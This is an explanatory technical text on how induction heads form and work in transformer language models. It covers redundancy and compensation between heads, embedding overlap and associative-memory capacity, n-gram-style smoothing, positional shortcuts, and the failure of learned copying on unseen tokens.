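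Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contributed most to the development of one induction head in a Pythia language model. They then retrained the model and, during the period when the head normally forms, either ignored those samples or repeated them. Ignoring them delayed the head's formation and repeating them sped it up, while doing the same with random samples had little effect. Highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML, was especially influential.

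Samples chosen for one induction head in Pythia 14M, the smallest model, also affected the model's other induction heads. This is consistent with several heads learning the same task from the same evidence. With either intervention, the heads eventually reached similar strengths. Timing may explain the difference from Wang and Murfet's result, since they changed the weights throughout training and Chen and colleagues changed the data for only part of it.

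### Compensation in language models

Chen and colleagues also measured how the other heads changed after these interventions, scoring each head from 0 to 1 by the average attention it gives to the correct position in a repeated sequence. In Pythia 14M, no score changed by more than about 0.1, and most moved in the same direction. In Pythia 160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped behaving as an induction head, while other heads grew stronger.

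Chen and colleagues interpret this as compensation, in which other heads take over one head's role. They suggest that larger models have more redundant heads that can take over. This is plausible, since Pythia 160M has 144 heads and Pythia 14M has 24. But the comparison involves only two models, and they call the observation preliminary. It also shows how induction develops under different training data, not how a finished network responds to damage.

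The latter is called self-repair. After an ablation, components in later layers receive different input, and their changed output may make up for part of what is missing. A head that takes over in this way is called a backup head. One can measure self-repair by comparing what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 4 and removing it lowers the logit by only 1, later components have made up the other 3.

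The weaker heads that Singh and colleagues found are not backups in this sense, because they are in the same layer as Head 3 and cannot respond to its removal. Singh and colleagues compare their result with the redundancy that McGrath and colleagues reported in language models in 2023, but that redundancy is between layers, so a later layer can respond to a removal in an earlier one.

Chen and colleagues removed the main induction head from Pythia 14M at successive stages of training. The resulting drop in the correct token's logit rose and fell with the head's attention score over training, which confirms that the head contributed to the prediction. The drop does not measure self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the missing head, because it is what remains after any such compensation.

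In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, two of the three models fell to chance on synthetic sequences without their induction heads. Some induction heads in those two models may have been able to replace others, but no other component could take over the task.

### Telling the kinds of redundancy apart

Extra components can be present for several reasons, and each calls for a different test:

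| Kind | What the component does | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Writes the same output as another head on every input | Removing one head and doubling the other's output leaves all predictions unchanged |
| Partial specialist | Does the same task as another head, but is better on certain inputs | The two heads make different errors, even on inputs of equal difficulty |
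| Alternative route | Reaches the same answer through other connections | Blocking either route alone does little harm, but blocking both does a lot |
| Leftover of training | Helped earlier, but no longer does | Ablation does harm at early checkpoints and none at the end |

None of the eight heads in Singh and colleagues' main model is an exact duplicate of another, since their induction strengths differ. Some may be partial specialists, given the errors on particular labels. The several previous-token heads are better candidates for alternative routes, because removing Head 1 or Head 5 has little effect. The V-composition route is not redundant, because blocking it alone ruins the model's accuracy.

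The clearest leftover from earlier training is the first-layer heads' direct connection to the logits. Early in training, their contribution through this connection reduced the loss, perhaps through stored associations between tokens. By the end, removing that contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although the heads themselves remained essential for other reasons.

A backup head can look like a leftover because it may contribute nothing until another head is removed. To rule this out for every head, one would have to remove heads in pairs, which means 28 tests in a layer with eight heads and 10,296 in Pythia 160M. These tests would still miss a backup that takes over only after two other heads are removed.

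## How does a trained model fit induction into too few dimensions?

Having several induction heads gives a model redundancy and more dimensions to copy through. A head in the smallest version of GPT-2 copies through only 64 dimensions, so two heads that use different dimensions can copy through 128. The hand-built circuit gives each token its own dimension, but GPT-2 can't do this because its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and even its residual stream has only 768 dimensions. It has to represent tokens with vectors that overlap.

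Overlap between token vectors can cause two kinds of error. If A's vector resembles that of another token in the context, the induction head may attend to the position after that token. If B's vector resembles another token's, the head may find the right position and still raise the wrong logit. Far more tokens can interfere with copying than with matching, because attention compares A only with tokens in the context, while B's logit must exceed that of every other token in the vocabulary.

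### How much do random vectors overlap?

Random unit vectors give a baseline. In d dimensions, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d, with either sign. Among N other vectors, the largest dot product with a given one is about √(2 ln N / d). For N = 50,000:

| Dimensions | Typical overlap | Largest overlap, by the formula | Largest overlap, exact median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
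| 64 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The formula is accurate only for very large N and d, so it overestimates here. In 64 dimensions, most tokens are nearly orthogonal to A, but the closest one overlaps with it by about a half.

This does little harm to matching. With orthogonal vectors and β = 11.5, the match receives 99 per cent of the attention among 1,000 positions. With random vectors in 64 dimensions, unrelated tokens score roughly between −1.4 and 1.4 instead of 0. The positive scores add more to the softmax sum than the negative ones take away, so the match's share falls to about 97 per cent. Raising β to 12.7 brings it back to 99 per cent. Even if the context contains the token closest to the match in the whole vocabulary, that token scores half as much as the match and receives only 0.3 per cent as much attention.

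Copying leaves less margin for error. Suppose the head writes a perfect 64-dimensional copy of B, and the unembedding multiplies it by γ. To give B a probability of 99 per cent against 50,000 other tokens, γ has to be about 15.4 with orthogonal vectors and about 17.8 with random ones. With random vectors, B is still the most likely token, but the logit of its nearest neighbour also rises by about 8.9. If another part of the model strongly favours that neighbour, the neighbour can overtake B.

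So 64 dimensions do not rule out accurate copying, and in principle even two would be enough. If 50,000 unit vectors are equally spaced around a circle, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. But the difference is only about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so giving B a probability of 99 per cent would require a γ of about 670 million. The number of dimensions limits the margin between the right token and the others, and that margin determines how much noise the circuit can tolerate.

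Trained embeddings can overlap less than random ones. A standard error-correcting code, the extended BCH code of length 64, has 65,536 vectors in 64 dimensions, no two of which overlap by more than 0.25. Among 50,000 random vectors, the closest pair would overlap by about 0.67. But training can also place tokens close together because they occur in similar text. That may help the model with other predictions while making those tokens harder for an induction head to tell apart.

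### Weight matrices as associative memories

*Birth of a Transformer*, which builds its induction circuit from overlapping vectors, treats each weight matrix as an associative memory. The matrix stores the pairs (u₁, v₁) to (u_N, v_N) as a sum of outer products:

W = Σ_k v_k u_kᵀ.

Given the input u_i, the score of a possible output v_j is

v_jᵀ W u_i = Σ_k (v_j · v_k)(u_k · u_i).

If all the vectors are orthonormal, the right output scores 1 and every other output scores 0. If they are only nearly orthogonal, each of the other stored pairs contributes a product of two overlaps, typically about 1/d in size. These contributions have random signs, so N of them add up to interference of about √N / d. This is about 0.06 for the paper's 65 characters in 128 dimensions, but about 0.29 for 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions. At 0.29, the strongest of 50,000 wrong outputs would usually score more than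 1 and beat the right one.

In this account, an induction circuit consists of three memories: the QK matrices of both heads and the output matrix of the second. To test a trained matrix, the researchers measured its recall, the share of stored inputs for which the right output has the highest score. Recall doesn't measure how far that score exceeds the others, so two matrices with perfect recall can differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate.

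The account also follows from how training works. When a matrix predicts one token from another and the embeddings are fixed, each gradient step adds outer products of output and input embeddings. The weight of each product depends on the difference between the correct and predicted probabilities. Gradient descent therefore produces a weighted associative memory, plus whatever remains of the starting weights.

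Real inputs combine several embeddings. At the position of B, the residual stream contains B's embedding, a positional embedding and the record of A. Because the matrix is linear, it responds to each part separately, and parts that do not belong to any stored pair contribute only noise. Its response to two tokens together is always the sum of its responses to each. An MLP layer can respond differently to the combination, and it can also remove interference by setting every score below a threshold to zero.

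In the paper's experiments, the output matrix learned its pairs faster with more dimensions, and with 128 it needed only a few steps. The main experiments kept the embeddings random and fixed. When the researchers trained all the parameters, including the embeddings, and added normalisation and a nonlinear MLP layer, recall developed in a similar way. With only 65 distinct characters, though, this is a mild test of crowding. The paper leaves open the effects of more structured embeddings, such as those that models learn from text.

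### How many pairs can a matrix store?

Later work calculates how many dimensions such a memory needs. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that sums of outer products can store N random pairs if d² is at least a constant times N(ln N)⁴. Two papers from 2026 replace this bound with a precise threshold.

The threshold follows from the interference calculation. The strongest of N wrong outputs scores about √(2N ln N) / d, and the right output scores 1. Setting these equal gives

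d² = 2N ln N.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this is the exact limit for random vectors as N grows. A matrix that retrieves every pair correctly exists above the limit but not below it. For 50,000 pairs, the formula gives about 1,040 dimensions. They also conjecture a correction for finite N, which would lower this to about 850.

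A plain sum of outer products needs more dimensions. Barnfield and colleagues prove that it works when d² exceeds 8N ln N, or about 2,080 dimensions for 50,000 pairs. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) explain the difference in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. In a plain sum, interference also changes the scores of the right outputs, so some are unusually low and fall below a high-scoring wrong output. The best matrices keep every right output's score just above the highest wrong one. Training can find such matrices, and in Giorlandino and colleagues' experiments trained matrices stored far more pairs than the plain sum.

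An attention head has a further limit, because the rank of its QK and OV matrices cannot exceed the width of the head. With 768 dimensions, a formula from Giorlandino and colleagues gives about 28,700 pairs for a matrix of full rank and about 8,700 for one of rank 64, which is almost a third as many pairs with a twelfth of the rank. These figures are approximate, because the formula describes very large networks and the trained ones stored more pairs than it predicts. The researchers also have not ruled out that the original problem allows more pairs when rank is limited.

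These limits apply to arbitrary pairs, where knowing one token's partner reveals nothing about another's. They don't prevent a single GPT-2 head from copying 50,257 tokens, because copying follows the same rule for every token. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the identity matrix already pairs each token with itself. A head that projects these vectors onto 64 dimensions can copy the tokens with roughly the overlaps calculated above.

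How easy copying is depends on the embeddings. In *Birth of a Transformer*, the input and output embeddings are independent random vectors, so the output matrix has to store an arbitrary pairing and the capacity limits apply. By those limits, the paper's 65 characters need about 23 dimensions with the best matrix and about 47 with a plain sum, well below the 128 available. The limits also apply to in-weights learning, where a head stores unrelated pairs of tokens.

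Matching shows the same contrast. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks how wide a layer's keys must be for every token to attend to one assigned partner, whatever else is in the context. With one-hot embeddings, a width proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size is enough. His construction gives each token a random signature of 1s and −1s. With signatures of length 64, the right partner scores 64 and a wrong one typically scores about 8 above or below zero. Dividing 8 by 64 gives the same 0.125 overlap as before.

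When the embeddings overlap and the partners are arbitrary, the keys need more dimensions. Adler proves that the total width of the keys across all heads has to grow roughly in proportion to m log m / d, where m is the number of tokens and d is the width of the embeddings. In his experiments with 64 to 512 tokens, the smallest total width that worked was about 1.19 times this quantity. He also found that many narrow heads did better than one wide head of the same total width, even though each token had only one partner. In the construction, each narrow head handles only some of the pairs, so fewer pairs interfere with one another. The advantage remained when Adler trained a one-layer transformer with GPT-2's embeddings on a retrieval task similar to induction.

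Spreading matching over several heads therefore helps a model when the associations are arbitrary. This benefit does not explain the eight induction heads that Singh and colleagues found, because their model could learn the task just as well with only one.

### Does induction work equally well for every token?

If a model has too few dimensions, it might perform induction well for some tokens and badly for others. In 2023, a researcher tested this informally on a two-layer attention-only model that interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had trained. The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions and eight heads per layer, so each head has 32 dimensions.

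The researcher considered two ways in which the model might save space:

1. *Compressed copies.* The current token B occupies only part of the residual stream, and the previous-token head writes a compressed copy of A into the rest. The induction heads then copy an approximation of B, through 32 dimensions per head.
2. *Subtraction.* The previous-token head adds −A to the position of B, which then contains B − A. The induction head uses this vector for both matching and copying. The last position already contains A, so adding B − A leaves B.

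Both need efficient compression. In the first, the copy of A can be rough because the head only has to distinguish A from the other tokens in the context, but the copy of B has to be precise enough to identify one token out of the whole vocabulary. In the second, A also has to stay accurate enough through two copying steps to cancel out at the end.

The test sequences had the form … A B … A, where A and B were random tokens and each gap contained ten more. For comparison, the researcher shuffled every token except the last, so that B almost never followed A. With p as the model's probability for B, the induction strength was

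S = ln[p / (1 − p)] in the original sequence − ln[p / (1 − p)] in the shuffled one.

A strength of 2.3 means that the odds of B were ten times as high with the original order as with the shuffled one. Shuffling leaves B in the context, so the measure excludes a general tendency to repeat tokens.

The researcher measured induction for 10,000 tokens, each as A and as B, averaging over a separate set of 256 sequences for each role. Induction was fairly strong for almost all of them, so the model had not saved space by handling only a small part of the vocabulary. But the strength of induction varied widely from token to token, which would not happen in the textbook circuit, where matching and copying are exact.

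The variation was about as large for tokens in the role of A as for tokens in the role of B. This counts against the first hypothesis, which predicts more variation for B because copying depends more on accurate compression than matching does. But that prediction is not certain, because a weak match also reduces how much of B the head copies, so uneven matching could produce just as much variation as uneven copying.

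The researcher also measured induction strength for tokens close to B in the unembedding and found that it was about halfway between that of B and that of random tokens. For example, if induction multiplied the odds of B by 100 and left the odds of a random token unchanged, it would multiply the odds of a token close to B by about ten, even though that token was not in the context.

Overlapping vectors should produce this spillover. The strength fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, but only slightly from the nearest to the fifteenth nearest. The researcher took this as a sign that something else was involved, perhaps an effect of B's presence in the context. But a simple boost for tokens in the context would cancel out, because the shuffled sequence also contains B.

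Random vectors alone show a similar pattern. In 256 dimensions, a token's overlap is 1 with itself, about 0.26 with its nearest neighbour, and about 0.21 with its fifteenth nearest. The measured spillover is larger, at about a half. Either the trained unembedding places neighbours closer together than random vectors would be, or the narrow heads make them more alike.

The researcher concluded that neither hypothesis explained the results well. The experiments measured only inputs and outputs, so they could not show which directions the heads used. Other models give partial evidence for both separation and interference. In Scherlis's two-layer model, the previous-token head copied into a new subspace, as the first hypothesis requires. In Singh and colleagues' models, the output of the previous-token heads seemed to interfere with copying, which would not happen if the subspaces were completely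 separate.

### Compressing compiled programs

To study limited space, Lindner and colleagues took models compiled by Tracr, whose algorithms are known, and used gradient descent to fit them into a smaller residual stream. Their case studies covered two programs, neither of which performs induction: one calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are x, and the other sorts a sequence of distinct tokens.

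A single matrix W compresses the residual stream from D dimensions to d. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. Lindner and colleagues trained only W. Their loss gave equal weight to penalties for wrong outputs and for any difference between the compressed and original models in the output of each layer.

The counting program, `frac_prevs`, originally used 14 dimensions. Twelve held the input embeddings, including a start token and a constant. The other two held `is_x`, which records whether the current token is x, and the final fraction. The model worked essentially as well with six dimensions, but its performance declined with fewer. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with eight dimensions to see what W had done with each variable:

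- *Mostly separate.* The input dimension for x, `is_x` and the final fraction largely kept their own directions.
- *Partly shared.* The input dimension for x and `is_x` overlapped somewhat, probably because they contain nearly the same information.
- *Overlapping.* The position embeddings shared dimensions. Only one position number is active at a time, so they rarely interfere.
- *Discarded.* The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, because the program only needs to know whether a token is x.

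The learned compression kept what was necessary for the calculation. The result differed from that of standard principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation.

Induction would allow only some of these savings. After the first layer, other variables could use the position dimensions. Token vectors could overlap as the position vectors did, since each position holds only one token. But a compressed induction circuit cannot discard any tokens, because any of them may appear as A or B. It also has to distinguish the current token from the record of the previous one, since both are present at the same position.

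The sorting program, `sort_unique`, showed that compression can change how a model represents a variable. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. Most of the difference came from `target_pos`, the position to which each token should move. The original used a one-hot vector with a separate dimension for every position, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a number in a single dimension.

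This happened even though the attention and MLP weights were frozen and the loss penalised differences in every layer. Ordinary training has neither restriction, so a learned circuit has more freedom to change its representations. For induction, the easiest such change to imagine is in pointer arithmetic, where a single number could replace a one-hot position. A single number would work poorly for matching tokens, because token identities have no useful order.

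### Crowding in learned circuits

Some learned induction circuits must use overlapping vectors because they have more tokens than dimensions. The copying model from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* had 64 dimensions for about 150 tokens, but it still copied strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly using the two textbook attention steps.

Crowding is a less certain explanation for the uneven strength of induction in Nanda's model. The spillover to neighbouring tokens fits that explanation, but nobody compared each token's induction strength with its overlaps inside the heads. A stronger test would train models of different widths on the same data. If crowding causes the unevenness, induction strength should vary less between tokens in wider models. Tokens in ordinary text also differ greatly in frequency, and extra width would not remove differences caused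 by how often the model copied each token during training.

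## Does learned induction follow the copying rule or the statistics of its training data?

The textbook circuit applies the same copying rule to every token, however common it is. Training only reduces prediction error, though, so a learned circuit may also use partial matches, default to tokens that are common in the context, or rely on associations stored in its weights. Some of these departures improve predictions in general, while others help only when new text resembles the training data.

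### Partial matches as evidence

With hard attention, induction amounts to counting. If a has occurred twice before and b followed it both times, counting gives b a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Two observations are weak evidence for such certainty. Designers of n-gram models, which predict from counts of short token sequences, met the same problem decades ago. They addressed it with smoothing, which moves some probability to tokens the counts alone would rule out.

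In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show that an induction circuit with a finite β also smooths. They study order-k Markov chains, in which the last k tokens determine the next token's probabilities. Each sequence has its own probability table, so a model has to estimate it from the context.

Their constructed circuit has k heads in the first layer, which copy the tokens 1 to k places back. A single head in the second layer compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position, and its score rises with every place where the two agree. The output layer reads the result directly as probabilities. Token m gets

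P(m) = [e^κ / V + Σ_M e^(β_M) N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ_M e^(β_M) N_M].

Here M is a set of places where the two contexts agree, and β_M is the sum of the attention scales for those places. N_M is the number of earlier positions whose contexts agree in exactly those places, and N_M(m) is the number of those positions that hold m. V is the vocabulary size, and κ is the score of a start token. Without a start token, both terms with e^κ disappear.

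When k = 1, a position either follows a match or does not, and the formula becomes

P(m) = [e^β N_match(m) + N_other(m)] / [e^β N_match + N_other].

Suppose that two of ten candidate positions follow an earlier occurrence of the current token, and both hold b. Of the other eight, one holds b and four hold c. When β = 2, each match has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a non-match, so b gets (14.8 + 1) / (14.8 + 8) = 0.69 and c gets 4 / 22.8 = 0.18.

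| Attention scale | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| β = 2 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| β = 5 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Hard counting | 1 | 0 |

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this is a mixture of simpler predictions. For k = 1, one is the exact-match count and the other is the frequency of each token in the context. The exact-match count has the weight

(e^β − 1) N_match / [(e^β − 1) N_match + N],

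where N is the number of candidates. In the example the weight is 0.56, and 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.3 gives the same 0.69 for b. With one match instead of two, the weight would be 0.39, and with none it would be 0.

Two classical methods do something similar. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the predictions of shorter and longer contexts in fixed proportions, while Katz back-off uses only the longest context that has occurred before. The circuit's proportions depend on the counts in each sequence, so it relies on shorter contexts when longer ones are rare. It also uses matches that classical methods ignore. If the last two tokens are *a b*, the circuit gives some weight to a position after *a d*, where only the older token matches.

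### The start token as extra observations

In the hand-built circuit, the head copied nothing from the start token. D'Angelo and colleagues instead give it a vector that adds the same amount to every token in the vocabulary. If β is very large and κ = kβ + ln(αV), the prediction becomes

P(m) = [N_match(m) + α] / [N_match + αV].

This is add-α smoothing, which adds α imaginary occurrences, called pseudo-counts, to the count of every continuation. In the example, with a vocabulary of five tokens and α = 1, b gets 3/7, or 0.43, and every other token gets 1/7, or 0.14. Token c's four occurrences elsewhere in the sequence don't affect its probability here, whereas partial matching with β = 2 raised it to 0.18.

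The start token receives 5/7 of the attention here, and in this construction that attention determines how confident the prediction is. In a learned model, heavy attention to the first token may make a head look idle.

### Do trained models smooth in this way?

D'Angelo and colleagues compared three kinds of two-layer model by measuring how far their predictions were from the true probabilities on chains with k = 2 and five tokens. The constructed model had fixed weights except for its attention scales. The other two, a disentangled transformer and a standard one with 64 dimensions, MLP layers and normalisation, learned their weights.

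In one task, each pair of preceding tokens had its own next-token probabilities, drawn independently and uniformly from all possible sets. Other pairs therefore carry no information about the current one, and add-one smoothing is the best possible method. Without a start token, the construction with β = 100 behaved like hard counting and did badly on short sequences. With β chosen to suit the length, it came close to the best possible predictions, as did the trained transformers. With a start token, even β = 100 worked well, and the trained models again did about as well as the construction.

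For k = 1, the formula for choosing β is

β = ln[1 + n / (αV)],

where n is the number of candidate positions. With five tokens and α = 1, this gives 1.1 for ten candidates and 5.3 for 1,000. As in the hand-built circuit, β has to grow with the context, but here the increase keeps the amount of smoothing constant, because the token frequencies always count for as much as αV exact matches.

In another task, pairs that shared their most recent token had similar probabilities, so partial matches were informative. The construction now had only two trainable numbers, the attention scales for the most recent token and the token before it. It performed as well as the two fully trained models, and all three clearly outperformed add-α smoothing with a fixed α.

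The three models also shared a mechanism, in which the first-layer heads copied from one and two places back and the second-layer head attended to both full and partial matches. The disentangled transformer's learned QK matrix had the same block structure as the constructed one. A match on the most recent token counted for more than a match on the older one. This weighting fits the way the task generates its data, but nobody has proved that it is optimal.

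Some of this agreement came from the training setup. The researchers fixed the start token's vector at its constructed value. In a model trained without a start token, they initialized the first-layer heads to copy from the right distances, so training only had to preserve that behaviour. The theory covers two-layer models and synthetic data, and natural text may require a different kind of smoothing.

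### Is smoothing a shortcut?

A circuit that gives c a probability of 0.18, though c has never followed the current token, does not apply the copying rule exactly. Whether that is a fault depends on where the sequence comes from. If it comes from a random process like the one with independent probabilities, b should get only 0.43 after two observations. If the text repeats word for word, b should get nearly 1, and the circuit with β = 2 gives it too low a probability.

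Many tests of induction use repeated sequences of random tokens, where exact copying is always right. On those tests, a circuit that estimates well from uncertain data would look like a poor induction circuit. A test could distinguish the two by varying the number of matches and how consistently the same token follows them. A circuit that smooths its estimates should become more confident as consistent matches accumulate, whereas the textbook circuit copies with full confidence after one match.

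The word "shortcut" is more useful for a method that depends on a regularity of the training data and fails without it. Smoothing is a mixed case by this definition because the evidence comes from the current context, but training determines how much to smooth, and a different source may require a different amount.

### Copying from a fixed position

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study a clearer shortcut. In their task, a trigger token occurs twice, and the model must predict the token that followed its first occurrence (the answer). During training, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the answer and the second trigger. The model can therefore find the answer from position alone, at (T + 1) / 2, where T is the position of the second trigger. For example, if ℓ = 5, the second trigger is at position 13 and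 the answer is at position 7.

A model can therefore score 100 per cent in training by copying from the halfway point, without comparing any tokens. This method fails when the two gaps differ, but an induction head still works.

Kawata and colleagues analyse a one-layer model whose input at each position already includes the previous token, so it doesn't need a previous-token head. They take one gradient step on the value matrix and one on the QK matrix. Induction and a positional shortcut both appear in the same QK matrix, and the data determine which is stronger. Varying ℓ weakens the shortcut, which needs a separate association for each value of ℓ, while adding triggers weakens induction, which needs one for each trigger.

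If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the relevant measure is

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ).

R is 1 when there is a single gap length, 0.17 when gaps from 5 to 14 are equally common, and 0.11 when gaps from 50 to 59 are. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns induction when R is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of triggers. Above a second threshold, which scales the same way, the model fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. They found a similar transition in experiments with ordinary training.

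### When memorised pairs already give the answer

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* analyses how in-weights learning competes with induction during training. In its example, "Turing" often follows "Alan" in computer science books, but "Baker" may follow it in other texts.

In the paper's two-layer model, common tokens have memorised partners and rare tokens have none. Let f_r be the share of rare tokens among the queries, and f_v the share of common-token queries whose answer is not the memorised partner. Memory then answers a fraction (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) of the queries correctly. On those queries the error is already close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to training the induction circuit. Its average gradient shrinks by the factor

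f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v.

If f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.2, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If this factor applied throughout training and nothing else changed, plain gradient descent would need about 3.6 times as many steps to form the same circuit. The factor is zero only if there are no rare tokens and no broken pairs.

The result describes the average gradient over all possible data, in an attention-only model with the symmetries and fixed value maps described earlier. It also requires that the memorised associations are already strong and the vocabulary size V is large. If memory adds δ to the logit of a token's partner, the error in the formula is of order Ve^(−δ) + 1/V. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term is about 2 when δ = 10, which makes the formula useless, but about 0.0001 when δ = 20. In the paper's experiments, the memorised associations formed well before the induction circuit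 did.

Repetition, by contrast, increases the gradient for induction. If the relevant pair occurs three times in a context instead of once, the gradient is about three times as large, provided the context contains many more irrelevant pairs. Together, the two effects would multiply the gradient by 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, so repetition could make up for most of the reduction caused by memorisation.

Even after the circuit has formed, memory and induction add to the same logits. Suppose memory adds 10 to the logit for "Turing" and an induction head adds 8 to the logit for "Baker". The model then assigns "Turing" about seven times the probability of "Baker", although the head has attended and copied exactly as the textbook circuit would.

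Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found evidence of both mechanisms in large language models. They removed the 50 attention heads that behaved most like induction heads on repeated random tokens. In one task, the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. In another, it had to classify items as sports, plants or animals after seeing examples. Removing the heads did little harm when the tasks used ordinary names and labels, but when arbitrary symbols replaced these, it hurt accuracy much more than removing random heads did.

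Song and colleagues suggest that the models use memorised facts for ordinary prompts but need induction heads for the symbols. This fits the sorting task, since a model can store the fact that a rose is a plant. It fits the other task less well, because the recipient's name depends on the sentence. Other heads that use the context probably contributed there. Even with ordinary wording, removing 250 induction heads reduced Llama2-70B's score on a benchmark of school mathematics problems from 59 per cent to 1 per cent, while removing 250 random heads reduced it only to 50 per cent.

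### From common tokens to a copying rule

Song and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to see when copying replaces simpler statistics. Each 64-token training sequence contained a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice. The vocabulary also had 64 tokens, some much more common than others. The test sequences used all tokens equally often and repeated a longer segment of 25 tokens.

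At first, a two-layer attention-only model predicted the most common tokens regardless of context. This reduced the error on sequences like those in training but not on the test sequences. After about 2,000 steps, the error on both dropped abruptly as an induction circuit formed. A one-layer model learned only to predict common tokens.

This use of common tokens differs from the smoothing that D'Angelo and colleagues describe. The smoothing circuit uses frequencies in the current sequence, so it adapts to a new source, whereas the early model used frequencies in its training data and made errors when those frequencies changed.

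Variety also mattered in a further experiment, where the repeated segments came from a fixed pool. Models learned the copying rule later when the pool was reduced from 1,000 segments to 750, and with fewer than 740, they did not learn it within 20,000 steps. Models with small pools could memorise the segments instead and still do well in training. Their attention patterns differed greatly from those of the models that learned to copy.

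### Does the rule extend to new tokens?

The hand-built circuit works for every token in its vocabulary, even those that never appear in training text. A learned circuit may work for familiar tokens in new combinations but fail for tokens that were rare in or absent from its training data.

*Familiar tokens in new combinations* are the easiest case. All the tokens in Song and colleagues' test sequences and the triggers in Kawata and colleagues' tests had appeared in training. Singh and colleagues' held-out label pairs also fit this case, but their held-out image classes were closer to new tokens.

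When tokens have dense vectors, there is reason to expect learned induction to generalise somewhat to new vectors, because the tokens share dimensions. A QK matrix that matches several hundred tokens to themselves in 64 dimensions is likely to act much like the identity on the whole space, and so to match a new vector as well, although the overlap between tokens also makes matching less precise. With one-hot vectors, every token has its own entry in the QK matrix, and an entry that no input uses receives no gradient. In Kawata and colleagues' model, for instance, training on a single trigger creates a match only for that trigger.

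Rare tokens are harder to study, because a model may still memorise a few facts about them. One solution is to give a token a new random vector in every sequence. The vector stays the same within a sequence, so the model can detect when the token recurs, but anything it has memorised about that vector doesn't help in the next sequence. Huang (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, does this for the whole vocabulary. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* uses the same method for its rare tokens, and its models still learned induction.

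This is good evidence that matching does not have to depend on memorised tokens. But it does not test how models handle unexpected input, because these models trained on random vectors throughout. It also does not rule out methods other than copying. When given English text in a substitution cipher, where every letter stands for another, Huang's model could work out most of the underlying letters from how they occurred together.

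An ordinary rare token is different again, because it keeps one vector that training seldom updates. Even if a model succeeds with resampled vectors, this vector may not stay easy to tell apart from others.

### Tokens that training never used

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) kept 100 tokens out of training and then used them as symbols in logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The models had ten layers and wrote out their reasoning, so they had to repeat symbols from the question. Standard models did well with familiar symbols, but when even one symbol was new, they failed by leaving it out or writing a familiar one in its place.

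Part of the explanation is that a token which is never the right answer has its probability pushed down throughout training. Lazić and colleagues identified a further problem, which is that the unembedding vectors of unused tokens become nearly identical. For ordinary gradient descent, they prove that each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p.

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and η is the learning rate. The length of the model's final vector is at most r, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either unused token. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the vectors move closer together at every step.

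In experiments with AdamW, a more common training method, the vectors became similar even without weight decay. The proof does not cover this case. The vectors may become similar because training pushes all unused tokens in much the same direction, away from the model's usual outputs.

Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so this collapse affects both matching and copying. If two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the attention scale is 11.5, a wrong match scores 10.35, and the right match gets only about three times as much attention. With orthogonal vectors, the right match would get about 100,000 times as much.

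Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies. They added heads that copy the input vectors directly to the output, and they varied the number of symbols used in training from 150 to 9,600. They also froze the token vectors or periodically replaced them with new random ones:

| Token vectors during training | Standard model on new symbols | Model with copying heads on new symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Fails | Can handle one new symbol after training with 9,600, but fails if all are new |
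| Frozen at their random starting values | Succeeds | Succeeds, with higher accuracy |
| Replaced every 100 steps | Succeeds with enough variety in training | Succeeds |
| Replaced every 100 steps, for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails after replacement stops | Succeeds, except with 150 symbols |

Freezing the token vectors was enough to make a standard model generalise. Much of the failure therefore came from those vectors, not from attention layers that couldn't handle new symbols. This is indirect evidence about the induction circuit, because the researchers did not look for induction heads and the logic problems require more than copying.

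Google's Gemma 3 models show the same effect. Their vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between these unused tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for a random set of used tokens. In the three larger models it was between 0.23 and 0.33, compared with 0.03 or less for random used tokens. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters.

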